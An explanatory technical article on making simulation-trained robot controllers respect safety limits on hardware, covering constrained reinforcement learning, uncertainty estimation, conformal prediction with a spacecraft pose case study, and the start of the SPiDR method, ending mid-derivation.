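# Uncertainty estimates and safety-constrained training for transferring learned controllers from simulation to hardware

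## Simulators, safety limits and confidence estimates

Many robots that walk, fly or handle objects now use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. Trial and error on a real robot tends to break it, so engineers usually train the controller in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, and then copy the finished controller onto the hardware. However, a controller that respects a safety limit in the simulator can exceed it on the real robot. One group of methods addresses this problem by estimating how far a model can be trusted in a given situation and using that estimate in a training procedure or run-time rule that enforces the limit.

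Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and one of the limits they imposed was on joint speed. One of the four-legged robots has twelve motorised joints and no cameras. Its policy, the trained function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes, receives a commanded walking velocity, the tilt of the body, the joint angles and speeds, and a short history of all these. It outputs twelve target joint angles, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques 4,000 times a second. The reward, the score that training tries to raise, is highest when the robot follows the commanded velocity with little torque and smooth movements. A separate score, the cost, increases by one twelfth at each time step for every joint outside its permitted speed range.

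After training with a safety constraint, the simulated joints stay within range almost all the time. Suppose the real robot then walks off a rubber mat onto wet, polished tile, and the simulator never modelled a film of water. A supporting foot slides. The torque that had pushed the body forward against friction now mostly accelerates the leg, and the knee motor exceeds its rated speed while the low-level controller keeps driving the joint towards a target angle suited to rubber. This example is hypothetical, but slipping is a known problem. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lists foot slippage on low-friction ground, joint collisions and excessive torque among the real-world failures of learned policies trained without constraints. The robot in this example was trained with a constraint, so its failure needs another explanation.

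### The limit as a budget

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem that maximizes reward while keeping expected cumulative cost within a budget:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J(π) is the reward it collects on average over a run, and C(π) is the corresponding total for cost,

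$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where c is the cost of taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one, so that later steps count for a little less. The number d is the cost budget, the largest expected cumulative cost a policy may incur and still count as safe.

Engineers find frequencies easier to think about than discounted sums, so Kim and colleagues convert a permitted frequency into a budget for the discounted sum. If a joint may exceed its speed range in a share D of time steps, the budget is d = D/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a permitted share of 1% becomes a budget of 1. They would prefer a share of zero for events like this, but the policy picks its actions with some randomness during training, which makes zero hard to achieve, so they set a small positive value.

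The budget applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally fail badly. With the same numbers, a policy could walk perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and drive all twelve joints over the limit at every step of the other run. The bad run scores 100 on the constraint, so the average is 1 and the policy passes. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call a budget in expectation insufficient for many scenarios for this sort of reason. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which concerns a two-legged robot named Bolt, caps the probability of a violation instead. That probability is over the states the policy visits, pooled across runs, so the same policy would still pass. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*,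 set a stronger requirement, that the whole trajectory, up to a fixed number of steps, must stay safe with at least a chosen probability. The policy in the example fails if that probability is set above 99%.

### A price that training adjusts

Reinforcement learning is good at maximizing a single score and has no built-in way to obey a limit. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which folds the limit into the score. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the textbook form:

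$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier is the amount of reward that training deducts for each unit of cost. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. The program first runs the current policy in the simulator, measures reward and cost, and changes the policy to raise the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. It then adjusts the multiplier according to how far the measured cost is from the budget. With a budget of 1, a step size η of 0.1 and a measured cost of 3, the multiplier rises by 0.2. Once the measured cost falls to 0.8, the multiplier decreases by 0.02, though it never drops below zero. Without this mechanism, an engineer has to choose the penalty for overspeeding by hand, alongside other reward terms that, according to Kim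 and colleagues, often number ten or more. This tuning can take months.

In practice the multiplier tends to oscillate. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses showing that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the cost overshoots its limit and oscillates around it. Its method adds a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit, and a term in the multiplier update that responds to the change in cost since the last round. Kim and colleagues replace the multiplier with a term proportional to log(d − C(π)), which falls steeply as the cost nears the limit. Because a newly initialised policy starts far over the limit, they first loosen the limit to just above the current cost, then tighten it as the policy improves. *CaT* (2024) treats violations as grounds for ending a simulated run early, and limits joint speeds and accelerations partly to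 ease the move to hardware. A motor delivering high torque cannot also reach its top speed, so *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) constrains torque and speed together with a set of linear inequalities.

These methods all solve the same problem. If obeying the limit reduces reward at all, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is positive at the solution, and C(π) must then equal d exactly. A well-optimized policy therefore reaches the limit in the simulator, or comes very close. This is a problem for transfer because the policy has little or no margin on the hardware, and even a small underestimate of C(π) puts it over the limit.

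### What the simulator leaves out

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real system respond to the same state and action. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) survey its causes in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* and stress that it is many separate gaps. For a walking robot, the worst is probably contact. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can alternate between sticking, slipping and lifting off. To run fast, simulators replace all this with contacts at single points, simplified friction laws and spring-and-damper ground. Even a correct friction law needs a coefficient, which is hard to measure and changes when the floor gets wet.

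Motors also introduce errors. Most simulators assume that a motor instantly produces torque proportional to the command, but real motors lag, have dead zones around zero, and drive gears with play in them. The electronics between controller and motor add hundreds of microseconds of delay and cap the current. As a battery drains, its voltage falls and so does the maximum torque the joint can produce, but simulators rarely model batteries. Simulated sensor noise is typically Gaussian with a fixed spread, whereas real noise depends on motion and temperature and is correlated over time. Messages between components arrive late or go missing, and parts wear. Each of these errors may be small, but Aljalbout and colleagues also note that policies can score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies, so training may steer towards the states where the model is wrong.

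They distinguish the gap between the two environments from the *performance gap*, the difference in a given policy's reward between simulation and reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer well from a poor simulator if it is robust to the differences. For safety, though, the relevant quantity is the difference in cost, and its sign matters because a simulator that understates the number of violations is hazardous, while overstating it is only a nuisance. Their measure of the dynamics gap is also an average over the states the real system visits, so nobody can compute it for wet tile, for example, until the robot or an instrumented substitute has been on that surface.

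The most common defence is domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. One simulated robot might walk with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a heavy body, another with 0.9 and a slow motor. The hope is that a policy that can handle all these variations will also handle reality, and it often does. Aljalbout and colleagues say the technique contributed to dexterous manipulation, quadruped walking and champion-level drone racing. It also underlies much zero-shot transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation runs on the real system without training on real data.

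Combined with a cost budget, domain randomization replaces the single constraint with an average over the draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, C_{\xi}(\pi) \le d$$

where ξ is one set of physical parameters and μ the distribution they come from. This is a second average on top of the first. Suppose the simulated cost is 0.2 on rubber, 0.4 on concrete and 2.1 on something slick, with equal weight on each. The mean is 0.9, inside a budget of 1, and the policy counts as safe although it spends twice the budget on the floor where it is in most danger. As and colleagues prove with a small constructed example that such a policy can break the limit in the real environment.

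Widening the randomization ranges helps up to a point, but ranges that are too wide make the policy overly cautious everywhere, a weakness that Kim and colleagues call well known. Randomization can also vary only the parameters a simulator has. For example, sampling a thousand friction coefficients for a point contact does not reproduce a film of water on which the foot loses grip once it starts to slide.

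### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the simulator cannot include everything, the next best thing would be a signal that the robot has left the conditions the model describes. The signal has to separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same when each is given as a single probability.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so more data cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. For example, a sensible person with no reason to favour either side would put the chance of heads at one half both for a coin that careful testing has shown to be fair and for a slightly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the estimate for the fair coin should stay at one half, because the result was luck. The estimate for the bent coin should rise to 9/12, or 75%, if the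 person began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric. Most of the uncertainty about the bent coin was epistemic, and further tosses would reduce it until only the coin's own randomness remained.

For the robot, the variation in how its feet land on familiar gravel is aleatoric uncertainty, and a policy can allow for it with a fixed margin. The uncertainty about its first step on wet tile is epistemic. Nobody has measured how large the errors are there, so no fixed margin is obviously right. The sensible responses are to avoid the tile or cross it very cautiously, and to collect data. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the robot can observe. To a robot without cameras, slipping on a puddle is random, but a robot with a camera and enough examples could learn to predict the slip.

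### Where the numbers come from

*Ensembles* are the most direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the usual version, in which several neural networks learn to predict the next state, each from a different resampling of the same data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. The variance represents randomness in the system, and the spread between the networks' means, called ensemble disagreement, represents lack of data. Suppose five networks predict a knee speed, each with a variance of 0.25. On rubber their means are 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 radians per second, and the spread adds a variance of only 0.004. On tile the means are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the spread adds 2, which makes the total variance about nine times as large as on rubber, with nearly all of it due to disagreement.

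The figure of 2 measures how much the predictions of several similar networks differ when the data do not determine them. It is not a probability. Frauenknecht and colleagues show in an example that this disagreement is low near the training data and rises away from it, as does the model's actual error, and they run the model only where disagreement is below a threshold. They state that this requires networks flexible enough to represent the true behaviour. If all five networks share a wrong assumption about friction, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

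*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but here they leave it on, feed the same input through the network perhaps fifty times, and take the variance of the outputs. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a full Bayesian calculation. However, the variance depends on the dropout rate the engineer picks. With a fixed rate, it need not shrink as data accumulate, although a measure of ignorance normally should. Only one network has to be trained, but fifty passes per decision is a heavy load for a robot's computer.

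*Evidential networks* need a single pass. Instead of a probability, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer. For a prediction of "safe" or "unsafe" with evidence amounts e₁ and e₂, the usual recipe is

$$S = e_1 + e_2 + 2, \qquad p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{e_1 + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{S}$$

where u is the uncertainty. With no evidence either way, the probability is one half and the uncertainty is 1: the coin nobody has tossed. With 50 units on each side, the probability is still one half, but the uncertainty has dropped to about 0.02, which is the tested fair coin. The appeal is obvious. The catch is that nobody counted anything. The "evidence" is a network output like any other, and whether it falls to zero on unfamiliar input depends on the loss function that trained it.

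*Conformal prediction* works differently from all of these. It takes any predictor, however crude, and turns held-out prediction errors into intervals that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Ma and colleagues give the common split version, so called because it sets aside some data for calibration. With n calibration errors and an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors by size and take as threshold the one at position

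$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 errors and a miss rate of 10%, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If it happens to be 0.8 radians per second and the model predicts a knee speed of 4.0, the interval runs from 3.2 to 4.8.

If the calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, then the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 old ones. It lies within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90% (ties can only raise this). No assumption about the predictor or the shape of the error distribution is needed, but exchangeability may well not hold between errors gathered in a simulator and errors on a real floor.

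The rule also sets the minimum amount of data for a given miss rate. A 1% miss rate needs at least 99 errors, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest of them. A 0.1% miss rate needs at least 999. Sequences are harder because a robot needs its intervals to hold over many consecutive steps. Dividing a 10% miss rate evenly over 50 steps leaves 0.2% for each step, which requires at least 499 calibration runs and gives very wide intervals. Ma and colleagues adopt a better approach from earlier work, which scores each trajectory by its largest weighted error and applies the rule to trajectories instead of steps. Ninety-nine trajectories are then enough for a 10% miss rate, not counting the data needed to choose the weights.

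### Checking the numbers

These methods produce numbers that purport to describe reliability, and someone has to check them. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of all the steps that a model labels safe with 90% confidence, about 90% should turn out safe. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

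$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. If 93% of the first group and 40% of the second are correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056.

For methods that output intervals, the corresponding measure is *coverage*, the share of test cases in which the interval contains the true value. An interval that includes every possible speed has perfect coverage but is useless, so coverage means little unless the interval's width is also reported.

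Both measures can look excellent while the robot is in danger. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in each of 1,000 predictions and is right in 990. Its ECE is zero. That remains true if the ten errors are the only ten steps on wet tile, because those steps made up just 1% of the test. Split conformal prediction has the same weakness. Its 90% coverage holds on average over situations like those in the calibration set, but the misses can be concentrated in one part of the building.

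### The case for pairing, and its gaps

One reason to combine a confidence estimate with a safety limit is that meeting a constraint in simulation is evidence only about the simulator. Every quantity in the Lagrangian update comes from simulated runs. As and colleagues, for example, used ordinary domain randomization to train policies for a four-legged Unitree Go1 under a limit on joint angle, and the policies that met the limit in simulation broke it on the robot.

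It remains unclear how often the difference matters. Kim and colleagues used constrained training and domain randomization to take seven robots over rough terrain, with no uncertainty estimate in the training objective. Ding and colleagues moved a constrained policy directly to a real gear-assembly task, also without such an estimate, and report higher success and lower peak contact forces. These results show that constrained training can transfer to hardware without an uncertainty estimate, though they are weak evidence about rare violations. Uncertainty estimation is also not the only possible remedy. Engineers could improve the simulator, tighten the safety budget, or make the robot walk slowly. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend low speeds and gentle manoeuvres at first, because model errors and delays then do less damage.

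The second premise, which is nearly a truism, is that an uncertainty estimate gives no protection unless it changes an action. If the disagreement between five networks rises sharply at the edge of the tile but is only logged, the foot lands exactly as it would have without the estimate. Actions include what people do, so an engineer who sees the log and keeps the robot off tile has acted on the estimate.

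Acting on the estimate does not necessarily help. The response may be wrong, and a trotting robot that freezes mid-stride because its uncertainty crossed a threshold will probably fall over. Or the response may help for a reason unrelated to the estimate, because slowing down frequently reduces slips even when the timing is arbitrary. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite a method called Dyna-SAuR as a success. It trains a safety filter, a rule that replaces an action judged unsafe before the robot executes it, to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. They report a hundredfold reduction in failures during learning compared with CMDP methods, but in a position paper that presents their own approach. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the CMDP methods had neither the filter nor the uncertainty estimate. A comparison with a filter that ignored uncertainty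 would be more informative.

Even if both premises are true, the argument also requires the uncertainty estimate to be high in states where the simulator understates the danger, and neither premise establishes this. For example, an ensemble trained entirely on simulated walking has no data on wet floors. When the foot starts to slide, its members' predictions may diverge because the motion is unlike anything in their training set, or they may all predict the grip of a rubber floor, which would keep the uncertainty estimate low.

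## Spacecraft pose estimation: does confidence calibrated in simulation hold on real images?

Testing whether confidence calibrated in simulation holds in reality requires real data with known answers, and spacecraft navigation has such a data set. A servicing craft that approaches a satellite to inspect, repair or remove it needs the satellite's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the camera. A dead satellite transmits nothing about itself, so the servicer must estimate the pose from images. Almost no labelled images from orbit exist, so engineers train the pose estimator on rendered ones.

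Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how well conformal prediction works under these conditions in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. They tested only perception, without running a controller, and a wrong pose had no consequences. The test matters for control because a controller with a safety limit would take the estimated pose and its uncertainty as input.

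### Rendered and real images of one satellite

The images come from SPEED+, a public data set with 59,960 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and two sets of photographs of a physical mock-up. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs have diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth. The 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs have a strong direct beam that causes glare. In a separate study of the same images, *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) notes that distances and poses have similar distributions in the rendered and real sets, so the gap is in appearance. The renderer uses a rough formula for how foil and metal reflect light, and it does not reproduce the hard shadows and saturated pixels of the real photographs.

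Chenni and colleagues trained a neural network, on rendered images only, to find 11 fixed points on the satellite. For each point k, the network outputs a most likely pixel q and a probability p for that pixel. With y as the true pixel, the error score for an image is

$$s = \max_{k}\; p_k\,\lVert y_k - q_k\rVert$$

The score is high when the network assigns a high probability to a pixel far from the truth. The split conformal rule uses the scores of the calibration images to set a threshold τ. Each point gets a disk of radius τ/p around its predicted pixel, where p is the probability the network assigns to that pixel. With a threshold of 2 pixels, a probability of 0.5 gives a radius of 4 pixels and a probability of 0.1 gives 20. The output is a pose set, which contains every pose that puts all 11 points inside their disks.

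Sometimes no pose fits and the set is empty. This is a useful warning, because the servicer can discard the estimate and back off. Chenni and colleagues use the term "missed failure" for a set that contains some poses but not the true one. This is dangerous because nothing in the output reveals the error.

Chenni and colleagues' correction changes only the calibration images. An image-translation network alters each rendered image to resemble a lightbox or sunlamp photograph. The satellite's outline stays in place, so the known pose is still the right label. They compute the scores on the translated images and set the threshold from those scores. This requires no labelled real images, but the translation network must train on unlabelled ones. Here it trained on the same photographs used for testing, which they acknowledge is a favourable setting.

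The table gives the results on real photographs, as percentages, for one of the two translation networks. The other network's coverage differed by at most half a percentage point.

| Photographs | Target coverage | Coverage, rendered calibration | Missed failures, rendered | Coverage, repainted calibration | Missed failures, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90 | 80.4 | 8.0 | 93.6 | 2.9 |
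| Lightbox | 80 | 31.2 | 41.3 | 92.8 | 2.2 |
| Lightbox | 70 | 10.4 | 43.5 | 92.1 | 1.3 |
| Sunlamp | 90 | 66.0 | 18.1 | 92.9 | 2.9 |
| Sunlamp | 80 | 10.6 | 40.9 | 91.3 | 2.6 |
| Sunlamp | 70 | 1.5 | 26.0 | 87.9 | 3.1 |

The drawback is much larger disks. In the example images at the 90% target, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The best-guess pose, an average over the set, also got worse, with its median position error on lightbox images rising from about 3 centimetres to 12.

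### A better model of the gap, or a bigger margin?

Coverage with repainted images barely changed as the target rose. At a 70% target, coverage on lightbox images was 92%, so the stated confidence still didn't match the observed frequency, although the error was in the safe direction. At a 95% target, coverage fell slightly short, at 94.5% for lightbox and 93.7% for sunlamp. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the network fails so badly on a few real images that the scores for those images exceed every threshold tested. Those images would presumably matter most to a controller.

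At the 95% target, plain rendered calibration, with no repainting, covered 96.6% of the lightbox images and 96.8% of the sunlamp images, more than repainted calibration achieved at any target. Because the network and test images were the same throughout, and coverage can only rise with the threshold, the rendered threshold at 95% must have been higher than the repainted one at 90%. An engineer could therefore have got better coverage than repainting gave, with even larger disks, by using rendered calibration and raising the target to 95%. However, the engineer could not have known from the rendered data that 95% was enough and 90% was not. Repainting has the advantage of giving roughly 88% coverage or better at every target, but these results don't show whether it does so by modeling the gap between simulated and real images well or by setting a generous margin.

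Dolgov's results are worse. That study used a simpler network that outputs the pose directly, and used 1,000 rendered images to calibrate a cone around the predicted orientation that should contain the true one 90% of the time. On new rendered images, coverage was close to 90%. For the more accurate versions of the network, coverage fell to between 21% and 38% on lightbox images and between 9% and 15% on sunlamp images. When the network was trained without augmentation (random changes to the training images), the cone would have to be five to six times as wide to restore 90% coverage on sunlamp images, and it would then contain about 78% of all possible orientations.

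The less accurate versions kept more coverage on real images, between 53% and 76%, only because their cones already contained about half of all orientations. The more accurate versions had smaller cones because training had greatly reduced their errors on rendered images, but their errors on real images fell much less. Training a policy right up to its cost budget removes its margin in a similar way.

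One estimator achieved 66% coverage and another as little as 9% on the same sunlamp images with the same 90% target, so no standard reduction in simulated confidence could work for both.

### Why simulated calibration fails

The conformal guarantee relies on a rank argument that assumes errors are exchangeable. When errors on real images tend to be larger than simulated ones, a new real error ranks near the top too often, and the argument no longer applies.

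Suppose a model's errors in simulation follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 either side of the prediction. If real errors are also normal but have a standard deviation of 1.5, the same interval extends only 1.645/1.5 = 1.10 real standard deviations and covers about 73% of real errors. Running the simulator longer does not help, because more simulated errors would only make the estimate of 1.645 more precise.

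The miss rate grows by a larger factor for stricter targets, which are the useful ones for safety. With the same widening, a 99% interval covers about 91%, so misses are nearly nine times as frequent as they should be. A 99.9% interval covers about 97%, so misses are 28 times as frequent as they should be.

Chenni and colleagues give a bound on the loss:

$$P(\text{covered}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{TV}$$

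The last term is the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the normal example it is about 0.19, so the bound is 71%, close to the true 73%.

*Robust* conformal prediction builds on bounds of this kind. It assumes a maximum distance between the calibration and deployment distributions and widens the interval to cover the worst case within that distance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a way to handle the sim-to-real gap. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) also calibrates on simulated trajectories and assumes that real ones are within a fixed divergence of them. However, the distance can't be estimated from simulated data alone. Covering the worst case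 can also make the interval much wider than necessary. A distribution at a total variation distance of 0.19 could put 19% of its errors arbitrarily far out, so no finite interval guarantees 90% coverage, even though an interval 1.5 times as wide would have been enough in the example.

### Long runs and new policies

The simplest way to combine coverage over the many steps of a run is the union bound, which adds up the miss rates. For 100 steps with 99% coverage each, the bound is useless because it guarantees only that all 100 intervals hold with a probability of at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. The true probability is higher, about 37% if misses are independent and 99% if they all fall in the same runs. Scoring whole trajectories, as Ma and colleagues do, avoids adding up miss rates, but each calibration point is then a complete run, which is easy to collect in a simulator but much harder to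 collect on hardware.

A harder problem arises when the policy changes, because calibration errors describe the states that one policy visited. If engineers retrain a walking robot to go faster, its feet land harder and its prediction errors change, even on the same floor in a perfect simulator. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that this happens even when the only change to a controller is a safety margin taken from conformal prediction. The new margin alters the trajectories and therefore the errors, so using an uncertainty estimate in a safety rule can invalidate the estimate.

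Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, demonstrate the effect with a simulated car and pedestrian. The car plans a path that stays outside a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position. The predictor assumes the pedestrian walks straight, but the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car. When the circle's radius (about 0.54) was calibrated on runs without this interaction, coverage of the pedestrian's path fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every new plan also gave coverage near zero at first, because each plan made the previous calibration out of date. Coverage recovered only when the plans stopped changing.

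Their remedy adds an allowance for the next change of policy:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

Here q is the conformal threshold from the latest runs, the norm is the largest change in any control command, and β bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of that change. The radius starts large and shrinks in stages. Suppose the radius is 2 metres, the latest runs give a threshold of 0.6 metres, and reducing the radius by one metre can shift the pedestrian by at most half a metre. The next radius is then (0.6 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or 1.07 metres. In the car experiment, coverage stayed at the 90% target and the radius settled near 0.78.

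The method needs a first policy that is known to be safe and a trustworthy value for β. In the car experiment it also used 1,000 runs per round, which few people would attempt on a real robot. The shift is not always severe. In a second experiment, one of six simulated quadcopters altered its policy, and even a fixed radius avoided every collision. The other five had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues think their behaviour changed little in response.

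### Reweighting and real calibration data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for the shift by weighting each calibration error by how common its input is in deployment relative to calibration. If slopes make up 5% of the calibration steps and 20% of the deployment steps, each error on a slope gets a weight of 4 and every other error a weight of about 0.84. With the right weights, the coverage guarantee holds again.

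*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that weighting the calibration errors works only if the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For a controller, the sim-to-real gap is by definition a change in that relation, since the same state and action lead to a different next state. Errors measured on simulated rubber therefore can't be weighted to match errors on wet tile. The problem with images is different, because Dolgov notes that the weights require the two sets of inputs to overlap, and rendered and real images barely do.

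Reweighting is better suited to a robot that encounters familiar conditions at different frequencies, which is one effect of changing its policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses reweighting to account for this effect, starting from a policy already known to be safe, but notes that the weights are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. Large weights also make the calibration data less useful. In an example in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group of inputs is about 21 times as common in deployment as in calibration, and some bounds then behave as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

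Calibrating on the real system is the most direct solution, at least for the policy and conditions that produced the data, but small samples leave the coverage uncertain. With 99 real errors and a 90% target, the coverage of the resulting interval follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. An unlucky set of 99 could give 85% coverage. With 10,000 errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

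*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies similar reasoning to complete runs of a controller with its safety filter, using starting states drawn from deployment. By its formula, 299 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the probability of a safe run exceeds 99%. Doing that many runs is laborious but possible with a walking robot, whereas nobody has the labels needed for a similar check on a satellite in orbit, which is the reason for repainting images.

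### Correcting the interval during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the interval as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

where α is the target miss rate, α with subscript t is the rate used to set the interval at step t, η is a step size, and e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. It works much like the Lagrange multiplier update, accumulating the excess over a target. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and so widens the interval, while each success raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss.

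Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever process generates the data, the observed miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}$$

With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the bound is 181/T. It falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, or about six minutes at 50 decisions a second. After 100 steps it is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing. In the normal example with the widened errors, coverage would take roughly 200 steps on average to climb from 73% to 88%. That is four seconds at the same rate, and a robot that steps onto wet tile may fall in less than one second. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the interval swing between too wide and too narrow.

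The rule also needs the true outcome after each prediction. A walking robot can measure its joint speeds just after predicting them, so the method could plausibly work for errors in a motion model. But Dolgov points out that a navigation system in orbit never learns the true pose, so it has no true outcome to feed back.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use the rule inside a controller that plans ten steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. A function h measures the robot's clearance from an obstacle, and the safety condition limits how much of that clearance the robot may lose in one step. Because random disturbances make the next clearance uncertain, Zhou and colleagues build an adaptive interval for the margin by which the next step meets this condition, and require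 the interval's lower end to be at least zero.

They tested this on a simulated mobile robot and a simulated quadrotor, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. Without the interval, the mobile robot failed in every run and the quadrotor failed in 55% to 60% of runs, but neither failed with it. A version with simpler, symmetric intervals also succeeded every time, but kept further from the obstacle.

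The experiment is good evidence for using a margin, but only weak evidence for adapting it, because Zhou and colleagues did not include a conformal margin fixed in advance. Their "time-varying" noise comes from one of two distributions picked at random at every step. This amounts to a single fixed mixture, so the noise distribution never drifted. They describe their theoretical result as safety with high probability, but their proof concerns the long-run average miss rate over steps.

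### Average coverage and coverage in dangerous states

*Marginal* coverage is the probability that the interval contains the truth over all situations together. *Conditional* coverage is the same probability given a particular situation x:

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

Conformal prediction guarantees only the first, even when exchangeability holds. The adaptive rule guarantees only an average over time.

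Dolgov measured the difference by sorting images by distance to the satellite. On rendered images, where average coverage was close to 90%, a position interval of fixed size in metres covered 93% of the nearest fifth of targets and 81% of the farthest. When Dolgov scaled the interval with distance, it covered 74% of the nearest fifth and 96% of the farthest. Scaling therefore puts most of the misses at close range, where a servicer has the least room for error. On sunlamp images, the fixed-size interval covered 58% of the nearest fifth and 0.1% of the farthest.

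Engineers can calibrate separately for each group of situations if they can recognise the group and have enough data from it. A robot that spends 1% of its steps on wet tile needs about 9,900 steps to collect 99 errors there, and it has to risk slipping to get them.

A controller may also make the dangerous misses more common than they are in random testing. A planner that searches for the fastest action inside the limit will tend to pick actions whose risk the model underestimates, just as training can exploit a simulator's inaccuracies. Intervals that contain the true value for 90% of randomly chosen actions could then do so for noticeably fewer of the actions the planner picks.

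## SPiDR: adding simulator disagreement to the safety cost

One way to keep training from exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies is to penalize states where the simulator is unreliable. SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) does this by running several randomized simulators side by side and adding their disagreement to the safety cost. As and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Training takes place entirely in simulation, and the aim is zero-shot transfer that keeps the real robot within its cost budget.

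### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

A policy π has cost C_ξ(π) in a simulator with parameters ξ and cost C_*(π) on the real robot. We can compare the two costs using a run whose first k transitions come from the simulator and the rest from the real system. The run is entirely real when k is zero and becomes entirely simulated as k grows. Each increase of k by one replaces one real transition with a simulated one, so the difference between the real and simulated costs is the sum of the changes caused by these replacements.

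Let V(s) be the discounted cost that the policy will incur on the real system from state s onwards. Using the real transition at step t instead of the simulated one changes the expected cost by

$$\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_*}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\xi}V(s')\Big)$$

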